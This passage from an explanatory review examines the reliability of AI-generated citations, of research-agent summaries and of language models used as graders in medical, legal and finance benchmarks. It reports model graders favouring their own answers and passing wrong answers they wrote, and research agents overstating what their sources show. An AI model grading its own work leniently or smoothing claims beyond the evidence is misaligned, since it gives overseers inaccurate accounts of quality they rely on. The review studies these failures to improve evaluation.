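| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

Many of the fabricated references looked easy to verify. Of the 33 that had a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to a paper, 21 linked to an unrelated article.

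The difference between depression and the other two disorders is large, but the researchers generated only one review per prompt, so one bad review could account for much of a disorder's rate. Narrower questions didn't always raise the rate. When the review was about digital treatments, the rate rose from 17% to 46% for binge eating disorder but fell from 32% to 24% for body dysmorphic disorder.

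*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found a similar pattern between fields. Ten models, most of them small, supplied almost 70,000 references from memory. Software could not match 27% of the references in language processing and AI to a real paper, compared with 39% in biomedicine, 42% in climate science and 50% in structural engineering, which publishes mostly in subscription journals. But the matching was strict, and more than half of the failures were probably real papers with slightly wrong details. Counting those as real lowers the overall failure rate from 42% to 17%. Some of the gap between fields may therefore come from garbled titles rather than invented papers.

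Newer models still invent references when they can't search. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, switched search off and asked three models for 100 recent references each on the intensive care of brain conditions, telling them not to fabricate any. GPT-5.3 invented 27, Grok-4 50 and DeepSeek-V3 8. The rates also varied widely between topics. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on dangerously high pressure in the skull, but nine of ten on each of two other topics. Seifi and Seyfi treat the differences between topics as exploratory because each model supplied only ten references per topic.

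### What search and citation checks can fix

Web search helps a good deal with finding references. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, asked the free version of ChatGPT-5, with web search available, for references on a heart treatment. It invented none when asked for ten at a time. Cardiologists who didn't know where the references came from rated 90% of them relevant, a higher share than for PubMed or three specialised literature search tools. When the researchers asked for lists of 11 to 22 clinical studies, 17% of the references were fabricated, all on emerging topics. A model asked for a set number of references may run out of real papers sooner in a new field.

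Language models can cite dead links even when they search the web. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten models and research agents from 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. In a second test, covering 32 fields and three models, the share of links that were dead, whether archived or not, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The amount written about a field can't fully explain these differences, because 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead in medicine, which is heavily written about, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

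This problem has a simple remedy. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that checks whether links work, and let them replace any that didn't. Confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three, although the program couldn't classify 10 to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it. A smaller model used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. Checking references against scholarly databases also reduces invented papers and wrong details, according to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026).

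None of these checks would catch the error in the coffee sentence, because the paper exists, its link works and it is about coffee and heartbeats. The checks would also miss a headline that presents a correlation as a cause, or a summary that doesn't mention that the subjects were mice. Finding such errors requires comparing the claim with the full paper, which current models often don't open.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how faithfully seven systems that search and write long reports represent their sources. Their software extracts a report's main conclusions, then searches the cited documents for evidence that supports, limits or contradicts each one. A language model scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, and the researchers treat 3 or more as materially misleading. On one set of research questions, 27%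 of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. Even for two open systems built specially for research reports, the shares were 55% and 61%.

GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Otherwise they relied on search results, which for Luna were typically extracts of about 600 characters. An extract that short often has room for a finding but not for its limits. The researchers then gave both models the full text of those documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both. These are the shares of misleading conclusions:

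| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped here, whereas a general request for accuracy backfired in 2025. The models here are newer, and "match your claim to the evidence" may also be more useful advice than "avoid inaccuracies". With both kinds of help, an eighth of Luna's conclusions and a quarter of Sonnet's were still misleading.

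These percentages depend on a model's judgement. When a person scored 73 of the conclusions, they agreed with only 62% of the model's verdicts of 3 or more. The improvement within each model is more reliable than the exact rates, because the same grader scored every version.

### When could expert checking stop?

A convincing test would use papers too new to be in any model's training data, half from heavily studied fields and half from obscure ones. Current models and experienced science writers would each summarise every paper from its full text. Specialists who had read the paper, but didn't know who had written which summary, would then mark every claim that was too broad, confused correlation with cause or left out an important limit. The models should be judged against the human writers' error rate, since people make these mistakes too.

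The test would need to be large. If a model makes no errors in n independent claims, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 75 faultless answers about microbes and cancer are therefore compatible with an error rate of 4%. To show that serious errors affect fewer than one claim in a thousand, the researchers would need to check about 3,000 claims and find no serious errors. They would need that many from the obscure specialisms alone to show that models are safe there.

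Researchers should also test readers. One group would read the paper, another the model's summary, and a third the human-written summary. All three would then answer questions such as which patients the result applies to. If the two summary groups did equally well, the remaining differences in wording between the summaries would matter much less.

The press team at *Science* could easily run part of this test, because it already produces several expert briefs a week. Eisenstadt thinks a repeat should take about a month rather than a year, because models change so fast, but she told Last Word on Nothing that there were no plans for one.

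## Do model graders agree with human experts?

HealthBench, XpertBench, LiveMedBench and NOHARM all use a language model to mark answers, so their results are reliable only if the marking is. Researchers usually defend a model grader by comparing it with human experts. They argue that if it disagrees with experts no more than the experts disagree with one another, it can replace an expert at a fraction of the cost. NOHARM's grader, for example, meets this standard.

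Critics reply that such agreement can hide serious errors. Two physicians may often disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 but both reject one that recommends a lethal dose. A model grader could agree with the physicians as often as they agree with each other and still approve the answer with the lethal dose.

### GPT-4 against dietitians and psychologists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether model graders agree with human experts. They wrote 25 requests for advice in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer to each request in their field, and GPT-4 made the same comparisons.

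When told to act as an expert, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Without that instruction, the figures were 64% and 60%. Random guessing would give 50%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%, so GPT-4 fell a little short of the replacement standard.

The experts and GPT-4 also compared the answers on particular aspects. These are the rates of agreement when GPT-4 acted as an expert:

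| Aspect | Dietitians | Psychologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional standards | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 67% | 80% |
| Clarity | 60% | 40% |
| Educational value | 45% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 44% | 67% |

GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as clearer, but the psychologists wanted short answers because too much information can confuse or frighten a client. Telling GPT-4 to act as a psychologist lowered agreement on clarity from 70% to 40%, perhaps because it then favoured technical language. In dietetics, personal advice means specific foods and amounts that suit the client's allergies and culture. GPT-4 noted when an answer suited the type of person asking, but rarely gave reasons as detailed as the dietitians'.

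The percentages for each aspect come from only about ten questions per field, so the fall from 70% to 40% is a difference of roughly three questions. The written explanations are better evidence. One psychologist called an answer "Like harmful, bad" because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed harmful or inaccurate advice of this kind, and its explanations mostly repeated details from the request or the answer.

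Szymanski and colleagues also had laypeople judge answers to the requests, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. The researchers suspect this is because companies tune their models on laypeople's preferences. GPT-4 may therefore have been a reasonable judge of what users like, but not necessarily of whether the advice is sound.

### How the definition of agreement changes the result

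Newer graders seem to do better. Li and colleagues compared rates of agreement with experts across 13 medical studies, and found that they ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Agreement was generally higher for narrow questions. Graders agreed with experts 89% of the time when checking individual statements in hospital summaries, but 73% of the time when judging mental health counselling.

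But these percentages depend heavily on what counts as agreement. In one study in the review, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Suppose, for example, that three experts give yes-or-no verdicts and split on 40% of answers. Any verdict on a split answer matches at least one expert, so a grader that tossed a coin would match at least one expert on 70% of answers (all of the split ones and half of the rest). It would match the majority on only 50%.

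*MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports on rare diseases, uses another generous definition. A grader and a clinician agree if their scores are within two points of each other on a ten-point scale. Two raters who each picked a random whole number from 6 to 10 would agree 76% of the time by that rule. (To its credit, the paper also reports chance-corrected agreement.)

The human standard can also be low. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, the standard was set by three medical students, one of them in the first year. Their agreement with one another was low (kappa 0.287), so a grader can match it without being very good. People can also differ in strictness. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three people judged the same 50 answers and found 52%, 54% and 70% of them appropriate. All four model graders were more lenient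 than the stricter clinician, so their verdicts probably made the systems look safer than that clinician's would have.

Agreement on ordinary cases may also be a poor guide to agreement on altered ones. Li and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on versions that the researchers had altered. Critics worry about this kind of failure because a comparison on the original concepts alone would have made the grader look dependable.

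### A test for replacing a reviewer

Law is a good test of the replacement argument because lawyers' own marks differ so much. In an earlier German study, 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, which is more than the 4 points needed to pass.

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of German legal cases in which each answer must name the relevant rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and state the result. They checked their grader, GPT-5.4-mini, on 45 answers: 15 by people working without AI, 15 by people using it and 15 by models alone. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each answer out of 100 without knowing who or what had written it. GPT-5.4-mini used the same rubric and also had a reference answer.

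The replacement test, which the researchers took from earlier work by Calderon and colleagues, compares the grader with each reviewer in turn. It sets that reviewer aside and uses the other reviewers' marks as the standard. For each answer, it checks whether the grader's mark or the absent reviewer's mark is closer to that standard. The grader beats the reviewer if there is statistically significant evidence that

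ρ_grader > ρ_reviewer − 0.15

Here ρ_grader is the share of answers on which the grader is at least as close as the reviewer, and ρ_reviewer is the share on which the reviewer is at least as close as the grader. The 0.15 allows for the lower cost of a model, so a grader can pass while being slightly worse than the people it would replace. The winning rate is the share of reviewers the grader beats, and the pass mark is 0.5.

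GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five reviewers on human-written answers but none on model-written answers. Its correlation with the reviewers' average mark also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64.

Small samples may explain some of the fall in the winning rate. Each reviewer had marked an average of 18 human-written answers but only 9 model-written ones, which makes it harder to reach statistical significance on the model-written answers. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the grader was at least as close as the absent reviewer on an average of 62% of human-written answers and 41% of model-written ones. Even the pass on human-written answers is uncertain, since with five reviewers the true winning rate could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.95.

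The reviewers agreed with one another about as well on the model-written answers (an intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, of 0.69) as on the answers people wrote without AI (0.71), so the model-written answers weren't simply harder to mark. A grader's preference for its own model family doesn't explain the result either, because all six graders the researchers tried did worse on model-written answers.

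The grader's agreement with reviewers fell on the correctness of the result, identification of the legal issues, knowledge of the law and depth of analysis of the main problem. One plausible reason is that students who write badly often know less law, so a grader can mark their answers fairly well by penalising poor structure, whereas models write in a polished exam style whether or not the law is right. On at least one part of the rubric, GPT-5.4-mini gave all 15 model-written answers the same mark. Nagl and colleagues also found that graders and reviewers tended to disagree when an answer reached its result by a different route from the reference answer. Fifteen answers are too few to show how much each of these contributed to the drop in agreement.

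This is a serious problem for the replacement argument because benchmarks mostly use graders to mark the work of models. A grader that has been shown to mark students' exam answers well still needs to be tested separately on answers written by models.

### When models track experts better than other experts do

The best evidence that models can replace human graders comes from a public hospital in Johannesburg. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), panels of two specialists reviewed the records of 300 patients and agreed on a diagnosis for each. For each patient, the panel also scored one model's diagnosis from 1 to 5. Three general-purpose models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored the same diagnoses, and the researchers averaged the three models' scores. A second human panel rescored 30 of the diagnoses.

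The table shows how closely the three models and the second panel agreed with the original panels. Rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the diagnoses in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| What they scored | Rank correlation, models | Rank correlation, second panel | Kappa, models | Kappa, second panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
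| List of alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The models did better than the second panel on every measure, although on safety their lead in kappa was only 0.01. The second panel's results are also much less certain, because they rest on a tenth as many cases. Neither the models nor the second panel saw the patients' records, which the original panels had studied in detail. The comparison therefore shows that the models did well against experts with limited information, but not that they could replace a specialist who had read the record.

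The models were also about one point stricter than the original panels on the five-point scale. Bassett and colleagues corrected for this by using the human scores to convert each model's scores to the panels' scale. The conversion reduced the gap between the best and worst diagnostic systems from 29% to 13%. Anyone repeating this in another hospital would probably need a few hundred expert scores first.

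A panel of graders also has a statistical advantage over a single grader. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, reports that a panel of three models agreed with individual clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.73 versus 0.64). But the panel's verdict is a majority vote, which cancels out some of the random mistakes that a single grader would make, so the researchers say the result does not show that the panel is more expert than the clinicians.

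### Consistent rankings, inflated scores

A grader can rank answers in the right order and still give every answer the wrong score. Suppose experts give three answers 2.1, 3.2 and 4.1 out of 5, and a grader gives them 2.9, 4.0 and 4.9. The grader's order matches the experts', but every score is 0.8 too high.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared model graders with human experts on replies to 1,000 messages from people seeking mental health support. Each message had one reply from a human and nine from models. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, producing 70,000 ratings, and four model graders rated the same replies. For each grader, the researchers compared its average scores for the systems that wrote the replies with the experts' averages, leaving out any system from the grader's own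 family.

All four graders scored empathy too high, by 0.58 to 0.82 points. They ranked systems well on guidance and informativeness, with a consistency of 0.85 to 0.95 (1 is perfect). On safety, consistency ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. GPT-4o's was 0.48, but the margin of error ran from 0.12 to 0.86, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o ranks systems well or badly on safety.

Part of the problem may be that most of the replies were safe. The experts' average safety scores for the nine systems ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance, so there was little difference in safety for a grader to detect. This partly excuses the graders, but there is still no good evidence that they can tell a safer system from a less safe one. Subtracting a fixed amount would correct a consistently generous score for empathy, but it wouldn't correct an unreliable ranking.

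The researchers averaged each system's scores over all 1,000 conversations before comparing them, so even the good results apply only to whole systems. A grader could misjudge many individual replies and still produce accurate averages.

### The same winner in a different order

Feng and colleagues checked whether model graders would reach the same conclusions as the physicians who compared OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same questions and pairs of answers, with the systems' names hidden and the order shuffled. The graders mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the ranking of the other three.

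The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau. Four systems form six pairs, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Averaged over the five criteria, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5; random rankings would average zero. On average, Gemini put about 4.4 of the six pairs in the same order as the physicians, and GPT-5.5 put only 2.4. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last on every criterion. Combining the three graders into a panel gave a tau of −0.067, lower than Gemini's or Claude's alone.

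This may make the graders look worse than they are. The physicians rated Gemini and Claude almost equally on accuracy, so reversing those two is not a real mistake, but it still lowers tau. The researchers also gave the graders no rubric and little guidance. More worryingly, the graders reported larger differences between systems than the physicians did, so a buyer who saw only the graders' verdicts would have been too confident about which product was better.

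### Ranking systems and certifying answers

Distinguishing between two uses of a grader helps explain much of this disagreement. A developer comparing two systems needs the grader to be right on average, while a patient about to follow one answer needs it to be right about that answer.

One can write the grader's mark for an answer as

mark = quality + bias + random error

When a developer compares two systems' average marks, random errors mostly cancel out, as in the NYU study, and so does a bias that affects both systems equally. GPT-5.4-mini's marks for model-written legal answers differed from the reviewers' average mark by a mean of 13.1 points out of 100. If those errors were random, they would shift a system's average over the 581 published cases in BenGER by only about half a point. But a single answer marked 58 could easily deserve a fail, which is any mark below 50.

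BenGER shows the difference clearly. Six graders marked the answers of the same 12 systems:

| Grader | Rank correlation with GPT-5.4-mini | Answers passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | – | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.97 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.92 | 88% |

The model graders ranked the systems in nearly the same order, but Claude Opus failed 42% of the answers and Qwen failed 12%. Pass rates still ranged from 46% to 62% after each grader's results were adjusted for its average difference from the human reviewers.

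The high correlations show that the graders agree with one another, which is weaker evidence than agreement with experts. The graders could share a preference for long answers, which would favour systems that write longer ones. BenGER's systems also differed widely in quality, with average marks from 38 to 69 on these cases. Feng and colleagues compared systems that were closer in quality, and the graders' rankings were much less useful there.

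If researchers know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its results for a whole system. *Med-HEAL* does this with a formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The grader flags 80 wrong answers and 90 correct ones, or 17% of the total. The formula gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true error rate.

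The correction can't identify the 20 wrong answers that the grader passed. Yet this grader agrees with the experts on 89% of the answers, which is above the median in the healthcare review. When a grader is used to certify single answers, its sensitivity to dangerous errors matters much more than its overall agreement with experts, and researchers should report that sensitivity separately.

Li and colleagues conclude that graders should complement experts rather than replace them, by handling routine cases and passing uncertain ones to a person. This works only if the grader is uncertain about the answers it misgrades. Another option is to approve an answer only if every grader on a panel approves it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* suggests that this may work better than a majority vote, though its sample was only 50 answers.

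If three graders like the one above made their mistakes independently, all three would approve a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. Experts would have to check every answer that the three didn't all approve, including 27% of the correct ones. But if the graders all missed the same errors, they would still approve a wrong answer 20% of the time, however many graders there were.

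## Can a model grade work it could not do itself?

Benchmark builders often look for questions that the best models get wrong, so a model may end up grading answers to questions it would also get wrong. Some researchers see little harm in this, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. Others think that a grader without the necessary knowledge will judge an answer by how fluent, long or confident it is.

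### When checking is easier

Some tasks are clearly easier to check than to do, because a grader can test an answer without knowing how to find it. No model in the physics test by Chandra and colleagues could find the equation behind a given curve, but anyone with a candidate equation can have a computer solve it and compare the curves. Formal proofs and computer programs that come with good tests are similar.

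A model can't grade work it could not do itself when nothing in the answer shows whether it is right. If a reply recommends 5 mg of a drug and the correct dose is 2.5 mg, a grader that doesn't know the dose can't find the mistake by reading more carefully. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a grader can only notice a missing referral if it knows the patient needs one. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

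Many professional questions combine the two. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The experts' answer spreads the $21,000 evenly, which makes the expense for the first nine months $7,875. Any decent grader can check that arithmetic. But the method depends on a rule that allows simpler accounting for leases of low-value items. An answer that used the normal method could reach a different result with correct arithmetic, and a grader unfamiliar with the exception would have no reason to mark it wrong.

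The biases described earlier, such as a preference for longer answers, could then determine the grade. Krumdick and colleagues also cite a study in which graders often ignored correctness when judging quality. So the second view seems right for questions that depend on specialist facts, unless someone gives the grader those facts.

### When the grader makes the same mistake

A grader that lacks the right answer might at least have low confidence in its own. It is worse if the grader has high confidence in a wrong answer and the model it is grading gave the same one.

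Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A grader works out its own answer to each question and accepts any answer that matches. It gets the same 80 right, makes the same mistake as the model on 12 of the other 20, and gets the last 8 right. Its report depends only on where the two match:

reported score = share both get right + share on which both make the same mistake

The grader's score is therefore 92% (80% + 12%) instead of 80%, even though the grader is the more accurate of the two, with 88 right answers.

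The grader catches only 8 of the 20 wrong answers, but a comparison with experts could easily fail to reveal this. The grader agrees with a perfect expert on 88% of the answers, and kappa is about 0.52, which counts as moderate.

If the developer then fixes the 12 shared mistakes, the model's true score rises from 80% to 92%. But the grader still has the wrong answers to those questions, so it rejects the corrected answers and the reported score falls from 92% to 80%.

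The grader's errors also distort comparisons between models. A model from another company might also get 80 questions right, including 10 of the 12 that the grader gets wrong, and share the grader's mistake on the other two. The grader would mark 70 of its correct answers and the two shared mistakes as right, for a reported score of 72%. Two equally accurate models would then be 20 points apart. This concern underlies the criticism that the NYU study of medical tools is circular.

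### Graders on questions they cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether real graders behave like this. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200. People then judged whether each answer was correct, and five of the models acted as graders.

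The researchers could therefore compare each grader's verdicts on questions it had answered correctly with its verdicts on questions it had got wrong. The table shows how well three of the graders agreed with the human verdicts (Cohen's kappa) when picking the correct answer from a pair. Each grader did this with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with a reference written by a person.

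| Grader | Its own attempt | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, all three graded far worse on questions they had got wrong, and Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, it graded better if that answer was right and worse if it was wrong. Graders were also more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

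The human reference restored most of the agreement on the same questions and answers, so the graders could evidently follow the answers well enough. They had trouble because they lacked the correct answer, not because these questions were harder to mark. With a human reference, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, reached a kappa of 0.63 on the questions it had got wrong, about twice GPT-4o's figure without one.

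These models date from 2024, and current ones could probably answer most of the questions. That fixes the problem for this set, but the problem returns whenever someone writes a harder set to test the newest models.

Statistical correction can't fully solve this problem. The correction described earlier requires knowing what share of wrong answers a grader catches, and in the worked example that share is 40% for one model and 90% for the other. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets a grader's error rates vary between kinds of answer. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by more than half. A study that would need 1,000 expert verdicts without model verdicts still needs at least 500, however many model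 verdicts it adds. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller.

### Medical questions with half the message missing

Sometimes a grader needs to notice that nobody could answer the question safely. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, a July 2026 study by the physician Koyar Afrasyab, tested this by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A good reply would point out that something was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. In one shortened message, the user asked for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression, and GPT-5.5 wrote a detailed plan but did none of these things.

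Four models replied to the shortened conversations, and the same four graded all 200 replies. The table shows how often each model gave an overconfident reply, first according to GPT-5.5 and then according to the three graders from other companies than its own:

| Model | GPT-5.5 as grader | Graders from other companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
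| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it graded itself and third, close to last, when the others graded it. Part of the difference arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient grader overall. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab estimates that it favoured its own replies by about 10 points, which could be chance in a sample this small. When the four models were combined, the preference for their own replies was statistically significant. The cause is unclear, and a model might simply prefer a familiar style.

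The graders were also more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. Of the 50 replies that people judged, this clinician accepted 52%, while GPT-5.5 accepted 84%, Claude 80%, Gemini 72% and Grok 66%. GPT-5.5 accepted 17 replies that the stricter clinician rejected, and rejected one that the clinician accepted. Only GPT-5.5 was also clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

The graders' acceptance rate was 21 points above that of the human majority for the full set of replies, and 29 points above it for the 28 replies to clinical questions that really did lack important information. The smaller set matters because the test was arguably crude. Software cut many of the messages in the middle of a word, and some of the shortened questions were still answerable. Afrasyab chose the 28 replies and was also one of the three people in that majority, so an independent check would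 be useful.

Adding graders didn't bring the verdicts closer to the stricter clinician's. Accepting a reply when at least two of the four graders did gave a kappa of 0.30 with this clinician, while Grok alone had 0.55. Voting did little to cancel out the graders' mistakes because they mostly erred by being too lenient. Requiring all four to accept a reply gave 0.56, probably because it made the panel stricter. The margins of error overlap widely, so using Grok alone or requiring all four to accept may not be better than the two-vote rule.

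The panel made the results more stable. Its ranking of the four models stayed the same whichever grader Afrasyab removed. But a panel of lenient graders can produce very stable results and still approve too much work.

### Giving the grader the answer

Of the remedies, giving the grader a reference answer has the best evidence behind it. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected questions about fire-safety rules that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official replies. One person asked how to measure floor area when an open-air corridor runs along the outside of a building. The fire-safety decree doesn't define floor area but refers to a decree on buildings, so a grader without knowledge of the second decree would have to guess whether an answer was right.

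Without documents, GPT-4o answered only 24.5% of the questions acceptably, by its own marking. But when it graded answers with the official reply available, it agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time, a kappa of about 0.74 when calculated from the study's counts. It accepted only about 3% of the answers that the raters considered wrong, but rejected 15% of those they considered correct. Many of the correct answers it rejected gave more detail than the official reply, and GPT-4o treated the extra detail as a mistake.

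The human raters were two of the researchers, who also worked from the official replies and felt the task didn't require legal training. The 88.3% therefore measures how well GPT-4o compares two texts. That may be enough for grading, because the agency has already done the legal work.

Experts don't have to write every reference answer themselves. On questions where people had confirmed that GPT-4o's answer was correct, Krumdick and colleagues found that model graders reached an average kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from another question, and only 0.21 with a subtly wrong reference. An expert's time may therefore be better spent checking many model-written answers than writing a few from scratch.

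References don't always help this much. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, graders with a reference did about as well as graders without one, or slightly better. Graders that had a reference and also had to reason step by step did worse than both. Perhaps the graders already had enough knowledge of language teaching to grade without a reference.

Exams that require long legal writing are a harder case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another model's marks for the exam differed substantially from the examiners'. One would expect this if the grader also lacked the knowledge, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

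Researchers can sometimes change a question so that it needs no model grader. Several of the physics problems originally asked for a formula, which people can write in many equivalent ways. Chandra and colleagues specified a value for each quantity and asked for a number instead. They had considered having a model convert each formula into a standard form, but this would have added another source of error.

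### Who should write the rubric?

Most open-ended work has no single right answer to grade against. A rubric can give the grader some of the knowledge it lacks, but only what the rubric's author thought to include. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by experts, laypeople and five language models for tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching. All of them wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised them after seeing a model's answer.

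The experts focused on facts and on preventing misconceptions that could cause trouble later. The laypeople cared more about whether an answer was usable and well presented. The models mostly wrote procedural checks on whether the answer followed the request. A grader using the models' criteria might confirm that a diet plan covered seven days without checking whether it suited someone with kidney disease.

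After seeing an answer, experts added criteria in response to its errors and laypeople added criteria in response to its gaps, but the models did neither. All three groups also shifted their criteria towards features the answer already had. A model that writes the rubric after reading a flawed answer may therefore treat the flaw as something a good answer should contain. It seems sensible for experts to write the first version of the rubric before they see any answers, although Szymanski and colleagues compared only the criteria and did not test how accurately a grader marks with them.

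### Mixed panels and human review

Panels of different models help most when one grader consistently scores differently from the rest. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score medical answers for seven kinds of harm and took the median score for each. One of the five had also written the answers. Gemma 3's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the panel's average, while a model designed for programming gave less than half the average for wrong or outdated information. The median limits the effect of one or two such graders, but it can't correct a mistake that three of the five share.

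Checking whether models agree with each other costs little and is a reasonable way to discard bad graders without expert marks, but it can't show that the remaining graders are good. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used this method to shortlist graders for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two small graders agreed with commercial models about as well as the commercial models agreed with each other. The researchers warn that graders can agree because they share a bias, and no dental hygiene expert has yet marked the same answers.

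Afrasyab's results also allow a rough test of sending uncertain cases to people. The four graders split on 13 of the 50 replies, and the stricter clinician rejected 10 of those, so they were worth reviewing. But a reviewer who saw only the split cases would have missed another 8 replies that this clinician rejected and all four graders approved. Those 8 were a third of the clinician's rejections. Checking a random sample of the unanimous approvals too would at least show how common such mistakes are.

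### When the experts are wrong

In the physics test, some of the human verdicts treated as correct so far were wrong. Chandra and colleagues initially thought that GPT-6 Astra had made errors in several problems because its answers didn't match the specialists' solutions. When the specialists checked again, they found subtle errors in their own work, and Astra's answer was correct in each case.

If someone had tested a model grader against the original solutions, a grader that worked out the physics correctly would have lost marks for accepting Astra's answers. Once graders are about as accurate as the experts, a grader that agrees with the experts more often can be less accurate. For example, if experts misjudge 10 of 100 answers, a perfect grader agrees with them 90% of the time, while a grader that repeats 6 of their 10 mistakes and makes none of its own agrees 96% of the time.

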